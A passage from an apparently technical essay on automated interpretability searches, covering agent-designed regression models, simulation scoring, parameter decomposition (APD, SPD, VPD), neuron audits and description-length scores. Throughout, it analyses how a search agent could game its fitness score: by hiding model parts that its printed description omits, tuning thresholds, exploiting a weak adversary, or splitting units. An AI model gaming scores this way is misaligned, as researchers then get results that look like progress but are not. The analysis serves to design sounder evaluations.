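The two models may differ in other ways, but adding the forest seems to have halved the rank while lowering the test score by only 5 percentage points. A search that rewards both scores will therefore favour hidden parts.

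The held-out tests can catch some of these omissions. The script computes many of the correct answers by running the fitted model, so a question about $x_2 = -2$ would reveal that HingeEBM's equation is incomplete. But every test uses simple synthetic data, and the hidden part contributes little when the data is nearly linear. It matters most on the 65 real datasets used to measure accuracy, and no test covers the models fitted to those. A description could therefore pass every test and still omit much of what the model does on real data.

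Using a stricter language model to read the descriptions helps a little. HingeEBM passed only 50% of the tests when GPT-5.4 read its description. Singh and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 often declined to answer when a description lacked the information it needed, whereas GPT-4o guessed and was sometimes right.

TeacherStudentRuleSpline may have a more serious problem. The paper says that it uses a large "teacher" model to predict batches of rows and a short equation as its description, but not which of the two predicts a single row. If the equation does, the description would match the model on any single-row test, while the accuracy score, measured on whole datasets, would come from the teacher. New single-row tests would not reveal the difference.

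*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) separates general hacks, such as editing the grader, from task-specific ones, which a reviewer can recognise only by knowing what real progress on the task looks like. Hidden parts are closer to task-specific hacks, but whether they count as hacks depends on the purpose. Singh and colleagues treat designing the description as separate from designing the predictor. A simplified equation may be enough for an analyst who wants the rough size of an effect, but it is not enough for someone who wants to know how the model computes its predictions.

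The simplest remedy is to have a script apply the printed equation to the real datasets and measure the accuracy of those predictions instead of the model's own. HingeEBM would then probably rank close to linear regression.

### How new the models were

Singh and colleagues say that the evolved models combine existing algorithms in novel ways, which seems fair. HingeEBM, for example, joins two established methods. Others among the ten highlighted models are barely new. One is a four-leaf decision tree, and another clips extreme values, picks the eight most useful columns and fits an ordinary linear regression. All ten use familiar parts such as coefficients, thresholds and tree branches.

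The agents recombined what they knew, even though the prompt demanded new models and the interface accepted almost anything. This result is useful for judging Claude's SAE search, where the task and the answer key both favoured directions. Each run produced only about 40 to 100 working models, so a longer search or a more capable agent might go beyond recombination.

The score may also discourage unfamiliar designs. GPT-4o was trained on many linear equations and can read them, but the description of a new kind of model would have to explain its notation. When GPT-5.4 was the reader during the search, the agent mostly produced linear models and small trees instead of hinge models. The change of reader may not be the cause, because this was a single run and repeated runs with only small changes to the prompt also differed a lot.

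### Applying the score to networks

*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) has already scored decompositions of real networks by simulation. The networks classified texts, for instance by the profession of the person described. The study decomposed the activations just before the output with several methods and described the most important parts in words. A language model read these descriptions, usually with some examples of the network's answers, and predicted the network's answers on new texts. This tests whether the parts together explain the output, whereas autointerp tests one unit at a time. Running more than 24,000 experimental settings cost about $7 in total.

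A language model can often guess what a network will do without any description, which is a problem for this search. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) chose a set of texts, half of which the classifier had mislabeled, so a language model that always gave the correct label would match the classifier half the time and score 0.5. Language models given no explanation or examples scored above 0.7 on several datasets because they tended to make the same mistakes as the classifier.

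Better descriptions did not always raise the score. One decomposition described "dentist" only by contrast with professors and scholarship, while another listed dentistry and teeth, and both scored 0.712 on that group of professions. When the team replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_1", the explanation that scored best was the name of the class behind each label, although it contained no information about how the network worked.

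Agentic-imodels largely avoids this problem because GPT-4o cannot guess the coefficients of an invented equation. The problem would be much worse for a decomposition of a language model, since any other language model can guess that "The princess lost" probably continues with "her". A search would need to subtract the score the reader gets without a description, and concentrate on inputs where the network does something unexpected.

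It should also use more than one reader. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports on language models trained to explain their own behaviour. Their explanations helped weak readers predict that behaviour but misled strong ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

A more basic difference is that Agentic-imodels lets the agent change what it describes. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) trained language models so that their stated rules matched their behaviour, by changing either the rules or the behaviour. Changing the rules raised another model's accuracy at predicting refusals from 36% to 92%. Changing the behaviour made the model safer, but it also altered the model that the rules were meant to describe.

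An agent designing regression models can likewise raise its score by choosing a simpler model, such as the four-leaf tree, which passed 71% of the held-out tests. In a decomposition search, by contrast, the network is fixed. If the agent could replace it with a simpler one, the search would reward the agent for explaining the wrong network.

Networks are also too large to print. A dictionary with 16,000 latents cannot fit in a few lines. Agents in Agentic-imodels kept descriptions short by limiting the number of columns, thresholds or branches, and standard models whose descriptions grew with the data were among the worst on the tests. ConSim showed the reader only the parts whose importance passed a threshold, so its score did not measure the rest. A search could exploit such a limit by leaving whatever is hard to explain in parts the reader never sees, as HybridGAM does with its forest.

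If the questions covered only the output, two descriptions that predict the same answers would also get the same score, even if only one matched the network's internal steps. A decomposition search could add questions about interventions, such as how the output changes when one part is switched off. The script would get the correct answer by intervening on the real network, and it could choose the parts at random so that the agent could not prepare for them.

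## Parameter decomposition and the objective that defines it

The automated searches described so far produced better SAEs and new mixtures of familiar regression models, but no new unit of analysis. Human researchers did introduce one during this period, the parameter subcomponent, which reached its current form through three methods: attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) and stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) in 2025, and adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD, because APD was taken) in May 2026. Since this unit already exists, we can check which fitness functions would have rewarded it.

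### Why the researchers split weights

An SAE describes a network's activations, which depend on the input text as well as on the network. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* of the VPD work objects that activations are only the inputs and outputs of a computation, so decomposing them does not decompose the model itself. The experiments in section 4 support this objection, because SAEs found interpretable latents in random networks that had learned nothing. An earlier post, Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, argues that the field is still better at interpreting the information that flows through networks than the machinery that processes it.

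Bushnaq and colleagues also object that transcoders replace part of the network with a function of a different form, usually a much wider one, which can perform computations that the original layer could not. Researchers therefore need a fairly clear idea of what the network computes before choosing a suitable replacement. A description that does not refer to the weights is also hard to use for editing them.

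Parameter decomposition treats all of a network's weights as one long vector and writes it as a sum of other vectors of the same length, called parameter components. Any combination of components is also a possible setting of the network's weights, so it can run on the original architecture.

Many sets of vectors add up to the same weights, so choosing among them requires criteria. The components should sum to the original weights (faithfulness), the network should need only a few of them on any one input (minimality), and each should be simple (simplicity). Filan (2025) discusses these requirements with one of the method's inventors in *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*.

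### From APD to SPD

APD used gradients to estimate how much each component mattered on an input. It kept the *k* most important components, ran the network with only those, and trained them to reproduce the original output. Other loss terms penalised complicated components and made the components sum to the network's weights.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) identified three problems with APD. Each component took as much memory as the whole network. Researchers had to choose *k* in advance, and APD found the right mechanisms in toy networks only for a narrow range of settings. Gradients are often a poor guide to the effect of removing a component.

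SPD solved the memory problem by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents. A matrix with 768 columns and 3,072 rows contains about 2.4 million numbers, but a rank-one subcomponent of it needs 3,840. The language model the group later decomposed has about 28 million weights outside its embeddings. Storing 38,912 full-size components for it would take about 1.1 trillion numbers, while the same number of rank-one subcomponents takes about 121 million.

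SPD replaces *k* and the gradients with small networks trained to predict each subcomponent's causal importance on each input. Causal importance is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much of the subcomponent the original network needs. SPD tests these predictions by removing a random amount of each subcomponent, up to the share predicted to be unnecessary. It recovered the known mechanisms in all the toy networks the group had used to study APD, and in two harder ones where APD struggled.

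One risk of learned importances is that learning the masks might yield mechanisms that the network does not have. A reader raised this concern in the discussion of *Attribution-based parameter decomposition*, the forum post that announced APD. The researchers replied that their definition of an inactive component was strict enough to prevent this, because the output must stay the same when inactive components are turned off in any combination and by any amount.

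SPD checked this condition only at random points, which was enough for toy networks but not for language models. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained with random removals alone, an optimiser could find combinations of supposedly unnecessary pieces whose removal made the predictions worse than random, so they developed VPD.

### The VPD objective

VPD writes each weight matrix $W^l$ as

$$W^l = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta^l$$

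where $\Delta^l$ is whatever the subcomponents leave out. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for computations in superposition.

A separate transformer takes the original model's activations at every layer and predicts a causal importance $g_{i,c}$ for each subcomponent $c$ at each token position $i$. If $g_{i,c} = 0$, removing any amount of the subcomponent should leave the output unchanged. If $g_{i,c} = 1$, the network needs all of it. The leftover $\Delta^l$ always has an importance of 0, so it is supposed to contain no necessary computation.

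The test multiplies each subcomponent by a mask:

$$m_{i,c} = g_{i,c} + (1-g_{i,c})\,r_{i,c}, \qquad 0 \le r_{i,c} \le 1$$

The mask always lies between the importance and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 stays fully on, one with an importance of 0.7 can lose up to 30% of its strength, and one with an importance of 0 can have any strength. Let $W'(r)$ be the weights after masking and $f(x; W)$ the network's output on text $x$. The training loss has five terms:

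$$\mathcal{L} = \beta_1\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}} + \beta_2\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{stoch}} + \beta_3\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{imp}} + \beta_4\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{freq}} + \beta_5\mathcal{L}_{\Delta}$$

- The adversarial reconstruction loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}} = \max_r D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x;W),\, f(x;W'(r))\big)$, averaged over a batch of texts. A second optimiser looks for the values of $r$ that change the output most.
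- The stochastic reconstruction loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{stoch}}$ is the same divergence with each $r$ drawn at random between 0 and 1.
- The importance loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{imp}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_c s_c$, where $s_c = \sum_i |g_{i,c}|^p$ and $n$ is the number of token positions in the batch. It pushes importances towards 0. The exponent $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, so that $s_c$ comes closer to a count of the positions that need subcomponent $c$.
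- The frequency loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{freq}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_c s_c \log_2(1+s_c)$. It adds an extra cost for subcomponents that many positions need.
- The leftover loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\Delta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_l\sum_{j,k}(\Delta^l_{jk})^2$, where $N$ is the number of weights. It keeps $\Delta$ small, so that the subcomponents alone nearly add up to the network.

The importance and leftover losses also appear in SPD. The frequency loss is new, and it discourages a single subcomponent from combining separate mechanisms, which the rank-one limit does not always prevent. Suppose one mechanism detects emoticons and another detects dates, and both write in the same direction $u$. Their sum, $u v_1^\top + u v_2^\top = u(v_1+v_2)^\top$, is still a rank-one matrix, so one subcomponent could implement both. If each mechanism matters at four positions in a batch, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{imp}}$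 counts eight uses either way. The sum in $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{freq}}$ is $8\log_2 9 \approx 25.4$ for the combined subcomponent, but $2 \times 4\log_2 5 \approx 18.6$ for two separate ones.

The total loss would make a poor fitness function. In Bushnaq and colleagues' main run, the coefficients were 0.5 for each reconstruction loss, $2\times10^{-4}$ for importance, $1\times10^{-4}$ for frequency and $10^7$ for the leftover. The leftover term contributed about 24 of the final total of 24.62. An agent told to lower the total could make nearly all of its progress by shrinking $\Delta$, even if the subcomponents became harder to understand.

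### Why the ablations are adversarial

A simpler test would remove all the supposedly unimportant subcomponents at once and check that the output stays the same, but it can miss subcomponents whose effects cancel. Suppose the important subcomponents give the token "her" a score of 2, subcomponent A adds 3, and subcomponent B subtracts 3. Removing both A and B leaves the score at 2, so A and B would pass the test as unimportant. But removing only A lowers the score to −1, and removing only B raises it to 5, so the network is using both.

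Random masks would reveal this pair, but they are poor at detecting many small errors. The table compares one pair that adds and subtracts 3 with 100 pairs that each add and subtract 0.3. The typical error is the standard deviation of the error when each mask is a random number between 0 and 1.

| Test | Error with one pair of ±3 | Error with 100 pairs of ±0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all unimportant parts at once | 0 | 0 |
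| Random masks, typical error | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Adversarial masks, largest error | 3 | 30 |

With 100 pairs, random errors mostly cancel, but an adversary can remove every part that raises the score and keep every part that lowers it.

The adversary can also be too strict. In superposition, circuits that the network is not using still add a little noise to the output, which stays small because its signs are random. An unrestricted adversary could keep only the noise with one sign and make a valid decomposition fail. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore evaluate their decomposition with an adversary that must use the same $r$ values for every text in a batch. A single setting cannot exploit noise whose signs vary from text to text, but it can still exploit parts that cancel on every text.

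On their own, the six subcomponents from section 3 gave "her" a probability of 0.895 in "The princess lost her crown". Bushnaq and colleagues found that this probability fell below 0.0005 when an adversary set the masks of the other subcomponents. The six subcomponents promote "her" but do not suppress the parts of the network that favour other words. When the team searched for a set that could withstand an adversary, they needed 150 subcomponents, which still gave "her" a probability of only 0.443 under attack. Many other methods for finding circuits use no adversary, so their small circuits may be incomplete in the same way.

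The full decomposition is only moderately robust. The KL divergence from the original model is 0.83 after the adversary takes 20 optimisation steps, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. Guessing uniformly among all tokens would give at most 10.8. Bushnaq and colleagues do not know how much robustness a good decomposition needs, and suggest judging it by the ablations people would realistically make.

### The 67-million-parameter experiment

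Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to all 24 attention and MLP matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents, and each token position needed 205 of them on average.

The team then compared the MLP subcomponents with transcoders for the same layers. Some transcoders wrote to one layer and others to several. The table includes the results from section 3 because they affect which unit a search would choose.

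| Score | Result | Unit it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at a given sparsity, each method trained in its usual way | Lower for subcomponents | Subcomponents |
| Loss at a given sparsity, all methods trained on the output and tested in the transcoders' training conditions | Lower for the best transcoders | Transcoders |
| Loss when test conditions change | Stable for subcomponents, much worse for transcoders | Subcomponents |
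| Intruder test against transcoders trained on activations | Similar | Neither |
| Intruder test against transcoders trained on the output | Higher for subcomponents | Subcomponents |
| Similarity between runs with different seeds | About 0.5 for subcomponents, 0.81 for single-layer transcoders trained on activations | Transcoders |
| Units in use as capacity grows | Flat for subcomponents, roughly proportional for transcoders | Subcomponents |

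Comparing sparsity fairly is difficult because the active parts differ in size. A subcomponent of an MLP matrix has 3,840 parameters, while a latent in a single-layer transcoder has 1,536. VPD also uses two matrices for each MLP layer. The team therefore counted active units per matrix, active units per MLP layer and total active parameters. The subcomponents' lead on all three counts disappeared once the transcoders also trained on the output (section 3), so at least part of that lead came from the training target.

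**Interpretability.** On the intruder test from section 4, the subcomponents matched the usual transcoders only after the team stopped counting subcomponents with importance below 0.1 as active. This change greatly improved the intruder scores but barely affected reconstruction: the loss with only the active subcomponents rose from 2.94 to 2.95. A search should therefore fix the threshold in advance, or an agent could raise its score by adjusting it.

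**Feature splitting.** Larger dictionaries often split a broad latent into several narrow ones (section 5). To test whether VPD does the same, Bushnaq and colleagues ran it with half, one, two and four times as many available subcomponents as in the main run. The number of subcomponents in use (those active at least once per million tokens) stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and sparsity and reconstruction barely changed. In the transcoders, the number of latents in use grew roughly in line with dictionary size, for dictionaries of about 4,000 to 32,000 latents.

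The masks explain why VPD resists splitting. Suppose it replaced one subcomponent with ten copies, each marked as important in a different context. In any one context, an adversary could also turn on the nine "unimportant" copies, which would make the combined output ten times too strong.

In a comparison of directions between small and large decompositions, 57.0% of latents in the smaller single-layer transcoder had more than one match (cosine similarity above 0.5) in the larger one, but only 2.7% of VPD subcomponents did. The 2.7% figure exaggerates the difference, because VPD subcomponents from different runs have an average best cosine similarity of only about 0.5, so many would not have even one match. The steady number of subcomponents in use is better evidence.

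Subcomponents and ordinary transcoders were about equally interpretable on the intruder test, so a search that used only this score would not have favoured subcomponents over transcoders. VPD's clearest advantages were its stability under changed conditions and its resistance to splitting. Both are close to what VPD trains for, since its loss requires the output to be preserved under many combinations of removals. These results show that the training achieved its purpose, but a supporter of transcoders could reasonably ask for a test that neither method had trained on.

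Editing the model is one such test. Bushnaq and colleagues changed the direction that one subcomponent writes, so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. They compared the edit with LoRA, a standard way to fine-tune a model by training a small addition to its weights. LoRA trained on 10 examples disturbed nearby text less than the manual edit did, but disturbed the model's behaviour elsewhere more. LoRA trained on 947 examples did better on both measures. The team says it chose a task where it expected the edit to work. The result shows that the subcomponent has a real effect on emoticons, but not that parameter decomposition is the best way to edit a model.

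VPD's most distinctive ability is decomposing attention layers in the same way as MLP layers. Most of the attention subcomponents it found spread across several attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. The transcoders in the comparison covered only the MLP layers, so the scores in the table don't measure this ability.

### Objections to the faithfulness loss

In the forum discussion of *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD), one reader argued that requiring the parts to add up to the original weights, which the paper calls the faithfulness loss, left the method with nothing useful to find. If a matrix carries many overlapping features from one space to another, the reader said, SPD will return the whole matrix as one block instead of one piece per feature. The reader also expected the parts of a network in superposition to add up to more than its weights, because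 several computations share the same weights.

One of the paper's authors replied that SPD returns a whole matrix only if the network uses it as a single linear map. If a nonlinear step follows and different inputs activate different neurons, SPD usually finds many pieces. The author added that superposition lets a network have more features than dimensions, but that it cannot have more circuits than weights. In the group's theoretical models, the circuits' weights add up to the network's.

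The reader was not satisfied, because an MLP layer's output matrix has a direct path to the model's predictions, with no neurons in between. The author answered that networks computing in superposition probably use these matrices as single linear maps, since reading out each circuit separately would add too much noise. In that case, SPD should show a single map.

VPD's later results suggest that the reader's practical worry was too pessimistic. On the prompt "< u , v >", the language model predicts the closing bracket with probability 0.547. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed one subcomponent from the output matrix of the last MLP layer, the probability fell to 0.158. They also found six separate subcomponents for emoticons in the output matrix of an earlier layer. VPD can therefore split these matrices into specialised pieces. This also fits poorly with the author's expectation that networks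 use each matrix as a single map.

In another unresolved disagreement, the reader thought that SPD could not find more pieces than a matrix's larger dimension. The author disagreed, citing a very preliminary result on a tiny language model. The VPD experiment does little to settle this. In the model's second layer, the four attention matrices each have 768 rows and columns, but Bushnaq and colleagues found only 15, 48, 226 and 97 subcomponents in use.

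The reader also pointed out that one of the paper's toy networks did not really compute in superposition. The author agreed that this made the network a worse test than the group had hoped. A search that scored candidates on that network could have optimised for the wrong kind of computation.

### Would a search scored on SAE metrics have found it?

A search that used SAEBench could not have scored parameter decomposition (section 5). A search with more flexible scores might have accepted VPD, the finished method, but it would first have had to keep the earlier methods, APD and SPD. APD needed too much compute to run on a language model. SPD's inventors tested it only on toy networks, and later found that random removals were not enough for language models. A search that kept only candidates with better language-model scores would probably have dropped parameter decomposition before reaching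 VPD.

The researchers instead continued because the methods recovered known mechanisms in toy networks. An automated search could also score methods by this recovery, and it might well have found the step from APD to SPD, which kept the goal and made it easier to reach. But someone first had to decide that the mechanisms to recover were pieces of the weights. The ground truth in SynthSAEBench likewise depends on a unit of decomposition that people chose beforehand.

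The researchers had to invent the objective along with the unit, because a new unit alone would not have been enough. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique that an agent could apply with one line of code, splits any matrix into rank-one pieces that add up to it exactly. These pieces would count as a new unit by section 1's test. But the split depends only on the matrix, not on how the rest of the network uses it, so there is no reason to expect each piece to have its own function. A VPD subcomponent is a plausible mechanism because the network can do without it on most inputs, even when any combination of other unnecessary subcomponents is removed too. That condition comes from the objective.

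Other objectives can be used to find the same kind of unit. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) also looks for directions in weight space, but finds them by reconstructing gradients instead of weights. Bushnaq and colleagues call the rank limit and the frequency loss "just one possible set of proxies" for simplicity, and say that the field has no principled measure of how simple a subcomponent is. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that VPD's decompositions of larger models are uninterpretable and edit poorly.

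An agent could search for better objectives, but it would need a fixed score to compare them, because each objective would favour the decompositions trained on it. The two measures Bushnaq and colleagues consider most important are the reconstruction loss under a fresh adversary and the average number of subcomponents needed at each position. These could guide a search for better versions of VPD, much as explained variance and L0 guide a search for better SAEs.

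The adversarial score depends heavily on the number of steps the adversary takes, so the search would have to fix that number and keep the agent from changing it. The agent could also find a decomposition that is not robust but scores well because the adversary's optimiser gets stuck on it. Bushnaq and colleagues recognise a similar risk during training, when the adversary carries its choices over from one batch to the next, so they start a new adversary for each evaluation batch. A search could go further and try several kinds of adversary, including some the agent has never seen.

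### A clustering test with the criterion fixed in advance

A mechanism can involve several matrices, but each VPD subcomponent belongs to only one, so researchers may want to group related subcomponents. They usually group by coactivation, putting together subcomponents that are important on the same inputs. They can also group by Fisher similarity, putting together subcomponents that push the network's output in similar directions. Mayner tested both methods for Goodfire in *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*.

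Before running the test, Mayner registered the prediction that Fisher would do better, along with the result that would refute it. Coactivation first had to score at least 0.60, where 0.5 is chance, at telling pairs from the same mechanism apart from other pairs, so that Fisher could not do better merely because the baseline was broken.

The main test used 20 published decompositions of toy networks with known mechanisms, 15 made with SPD and 5 with VPD. A second test used 27 artificial decompositions with planted groups. Both tests scored the groups with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when the groups are exactly right and about 0 when they are no better than chance. The table also includes K-FAC, a related measure that takes each subcomponent's inputs into account. The last column shows how much further each method's groups moved the 67-million-parameter language model's predictions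 from the original predictions than coactivation's groups did.

| Grouping method | Published toy decompositions | Planted groups | Extra KL score on the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coactivation | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0 |
| K-FAC | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.011 |
| Fisher | −0.01 | 0.36 | 0.011 |

On the published decompositions, coactivation was almost perfect and Fisher was no better than chance, which refuted the prediction. Fisher led on the planted groups, but coactivation had failed its own check there, with scores below 0.60, so Mayner did not count this as a win for Fisher. A search that used only the planted benchmark would have chosen Fisher and performed badly on the published decompositions.

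One likely reason Fisher failed is that different mechanisms can have the same effect. In an artificial case where two mechanisms responded to unrelated inputs but pushed the output the same way, coactivation beat Fisher by 0.48.

The original rules for the language-model test required that no document appear in both the tuning and test data, but the dataset had no document labels, so Mayner recorded no verdict. Mayner then finalized a revised plan, which separated the data by text sequence, before calculating any test results. The revised plan compared coactivation mainly with K-FAC and another gradient-based measure, and used Fisher as a control. Mayner chose the number of groups on separate validation data, then ran the test on 196 sealed sequences for each of four random seeds. Coactivation outperformed all three alternatives.

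Coactivation's groups also mattered more for specific predictions. For the prompt "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", removing the groups selected by coactivation lowered the log-probability of "her" by 14.2, while removing those selected by K-FAC lowered it by only 1.8. But removing the gradient-based groups had less effect on unrelated text.

The fixed rules make these results more trustworthy than a comparison whose criterion was chosen afterwards, but they don't make the criterion neutral. The language-model test measured how well the model's predictions were preserved when only some groups were kept, which may favour a method that groups subcomponents by when the model needs them. The test was a fair way to choose a grouping method for VPD, but it took VPD's subcomponents and importance values as given, so it could not show whether another unit would be better.

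## Scores that can compare neurons, latents and weight components

A search can choose between units of analysis only if its score applies to all of them. Neurons are a good test of such scores. Researchers largely abandoned them for SAE latents, but in 2026 several groups argued that this was a mistake. Much of the disagreement that followed was about what to count. Scoring by description length, which converts every kind of unit into bits, or by performance on practical tasks avoids part of this problem.

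### The return to neurons

In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata reported a preliminary audit of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that takes both positive and negative values has two. The audit estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand the other 2–4%.

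Cammarata argues that most apparently mixed neurons have a unifying theme that researchers missed. The best-known example, in the image model InceptionV1, fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that it also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, and that rounded shapes lower its activation. Other neurons also start responding to related things during training. One that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

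Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the model with ordinary architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and 99–100% of the last-layer neurons in the retrained model were easy to interpret.

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has more precise tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides its neurons into blocks called experts and sends each token to only a few of them. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. Agents wrote a description of each neuron, and a language model used it to predict whether the neuron would fire on a text. The predictions were 95% accurate, but the comparison texts were random, which makes the test easy (section 4).

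A harder test used the descriptions to simulate the neuron token by token where it fires strongly. The simulated activations repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neuron that the best possible simulation could have repaired. A search could apply this test to any unit with a strength on each token, and vague descriptions would score poorly.

Shone and Dunlap studied what neurons add to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" in two unrelated facts, one about the Gospel writer and one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper. The automated description of when this neuron fires doesn't mention the name. Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented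 concepts related to the fact.

Critics mostly questioned the size of the advance. According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda thought the essay defined a single meaning too loosely and did not much change the big picture. Thezvi's review of the reactions, *I Can See Everything*, points out that the apparent jump from 1.7% to 90% compares neurons in GPT-2 XL with poles in a much newer model. Cammarata's 70% for GPT-2 XL (section 1) is a closer comparison, although the method of judging the neurons had also changed.

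Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% depends on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one thing, and warns against optimising a single "cleanliness" score. In a search, an agent could exploit this looseness by writing broader descriptions to raise the score.

### How neurons do on scores made for SAEs

Neurons reconstruct their own layer perfectly (section 2), and they would also get a perfect score for agreement between seeds, since splitting a trained network into its neurons requires no further training. Neither result is evidence that neurons are good units.

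Neurons score very badly on L0 because a neuron's activation is rarely exactly zero in recent models, so a strict count includes almost the whole layer. A fairer count includes only the neurons that the model needs. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured this in 23 open models, allowing loss to rise by at most 2.9%, a figure taken from Tigges and colleagues.

| Model family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token |
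|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold. The largest model is therefore cleaner than the smallest when measured by share, but less clean when measured by number.

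The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers, so it needs about 4,600 neurons per layer, while researchers usually compare SAEs at an L0 of a few hundred or less. The comparison is somewhat biased against neurons because inneratom-ai removed them from every layer at once, so errors could build up, whereas researchers usually insert an SAE at a single layer.

Neurons do much better when the score counts only the units that matter for one behaviour. Arora and colleagues tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where the model should continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". They used 300 pairs of sentences to estimate how much each unit affected the choice of verb, kept the most important units as the circuit $C$, and set all the others to their average activations. On 40 held-out pairs they then measured

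$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is how strongly the model prefers the correct verb, $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit set to its average. A second score measures whether the preference disappears when only the circuit's units are set to their averages. About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect results on both scores, similar to the number of SAE latents needed.

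Earlier comparisons favoured SAEs partly because researchers tested them against the coordinates of an MLP layer's output, which are mixtures of neurons. Circuits counted in the neurons themselves, before the layer mixes them, were about 100 times smaller. Better estimates of each unit's effect closed the remaining gap between neurons and SAEs, so a search that compares units this way should use the same estimation method for all of them.

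This score also works for weight components, because a script can remove those too. But the test covered four simple sentence templates, and it set the unused units to their averages instead of letting an adversary choose their values. The small circuit for "her" in section 8 failed against an adversary, and these circuits might fail too.

### The same network under different counts

The result from Tigges and colleagues depends heavily on the definition of a unit. For each token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts. They did not count or remove neurons in the shared expert, a block that every token uses. The counts below are for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with a rise in loss of about 2.9%. The second row is calculated from the first, and the last two come from inneratom-ai.

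| What the count includes | Share of units kept |
|---|---|
| Neurons in the chosen experts | 7.8% |
| Poles in the chosen experts | 3.9% |
| Neurons in the chosen and shared experts, same rule for removal | About 18% |
| Neurons in the chosen and shared experts, ranked together | 12% |

Splitting each neuron by sign halves the share of active units without changing the network, because it doubles the number of units while the number active stays the same. An agent rewarded for a low share could keep splitting them. In models like this one, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, so the agent could split each neuron into four by the signs of those numbers.

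Splitting neurons into poles also affects how interpretable they appear. If 90% of poles have one main job, then between 80% and 90% of neurons have one main job on each side. But the two jobs may be unrelated, in which case the neuron counts as two clean poles if its sides are scored separately, or as one polysemantic neuron if they are scored together. Shone and Dunlap use a third definition for their 1% figure, counting only cases where a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at the same time.

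Scores also depend on the choice of inputs. inneratom-ai found that expert neurons look unusually selective when tested only on the tokens that the model sends to their expert. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore comes from the sorting. inneratom-ai has not yet repeated this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

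### Description length as a common currency

Imagine sending someone a layer's activations on $N$ inputs. The message first lists the parts, and then, for each input, names the active parts and gives their strengths. Its length in bits is

$$B = M d b + N\left[\log_2\binom{M}{k} + k s\right]$$

where $M$ is the number of parts, $d$ is how many numbers each part contains, $b$ is the bits per number, $k$ is how many parts are active on an input, and $s$ is the bits per strength. The term $\binom{M}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ parts from $M$, and its logarithm is the number of bits needed to name one choice. If the reconstruction is imperfect, the message also needs bits to correct it.

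Suppose activations have 16 coordinates of 8 bits each, and each strength takes 4 bits. A wide dictionary has 1,024 parts and uses two on each input, while a narrow one has 32 parts and uses eight. Both reconstruct the activations equally well. The table also includes the raw activations and a lookup table that stores every activation as its own part.

| Description | Bits to list the parts | Bits per input | Total for 1,000 inputs | Total for 100,000 inputs |
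|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide dictionary | 131,072 | 27 | 158,000 | 2.8 million |
| Narrow dictionary | 4,096 | 55 | 59,000 | 5.5 million |
| Lookup table | 128 per input | 10–17 | 138,000 | 14.5 million |
| Raw activations | 0 | 128 | 128,000 | 12.8 million |

L0 ranks the lookup table first, the wide dictionary second and the narrow one third, whatever the amount of data. Description length ranks the narrow dictionary first up to about 4,500 inputs. Above that, it ranks the wide one first, because the bits needed to list the parts are spread over enough inputs.

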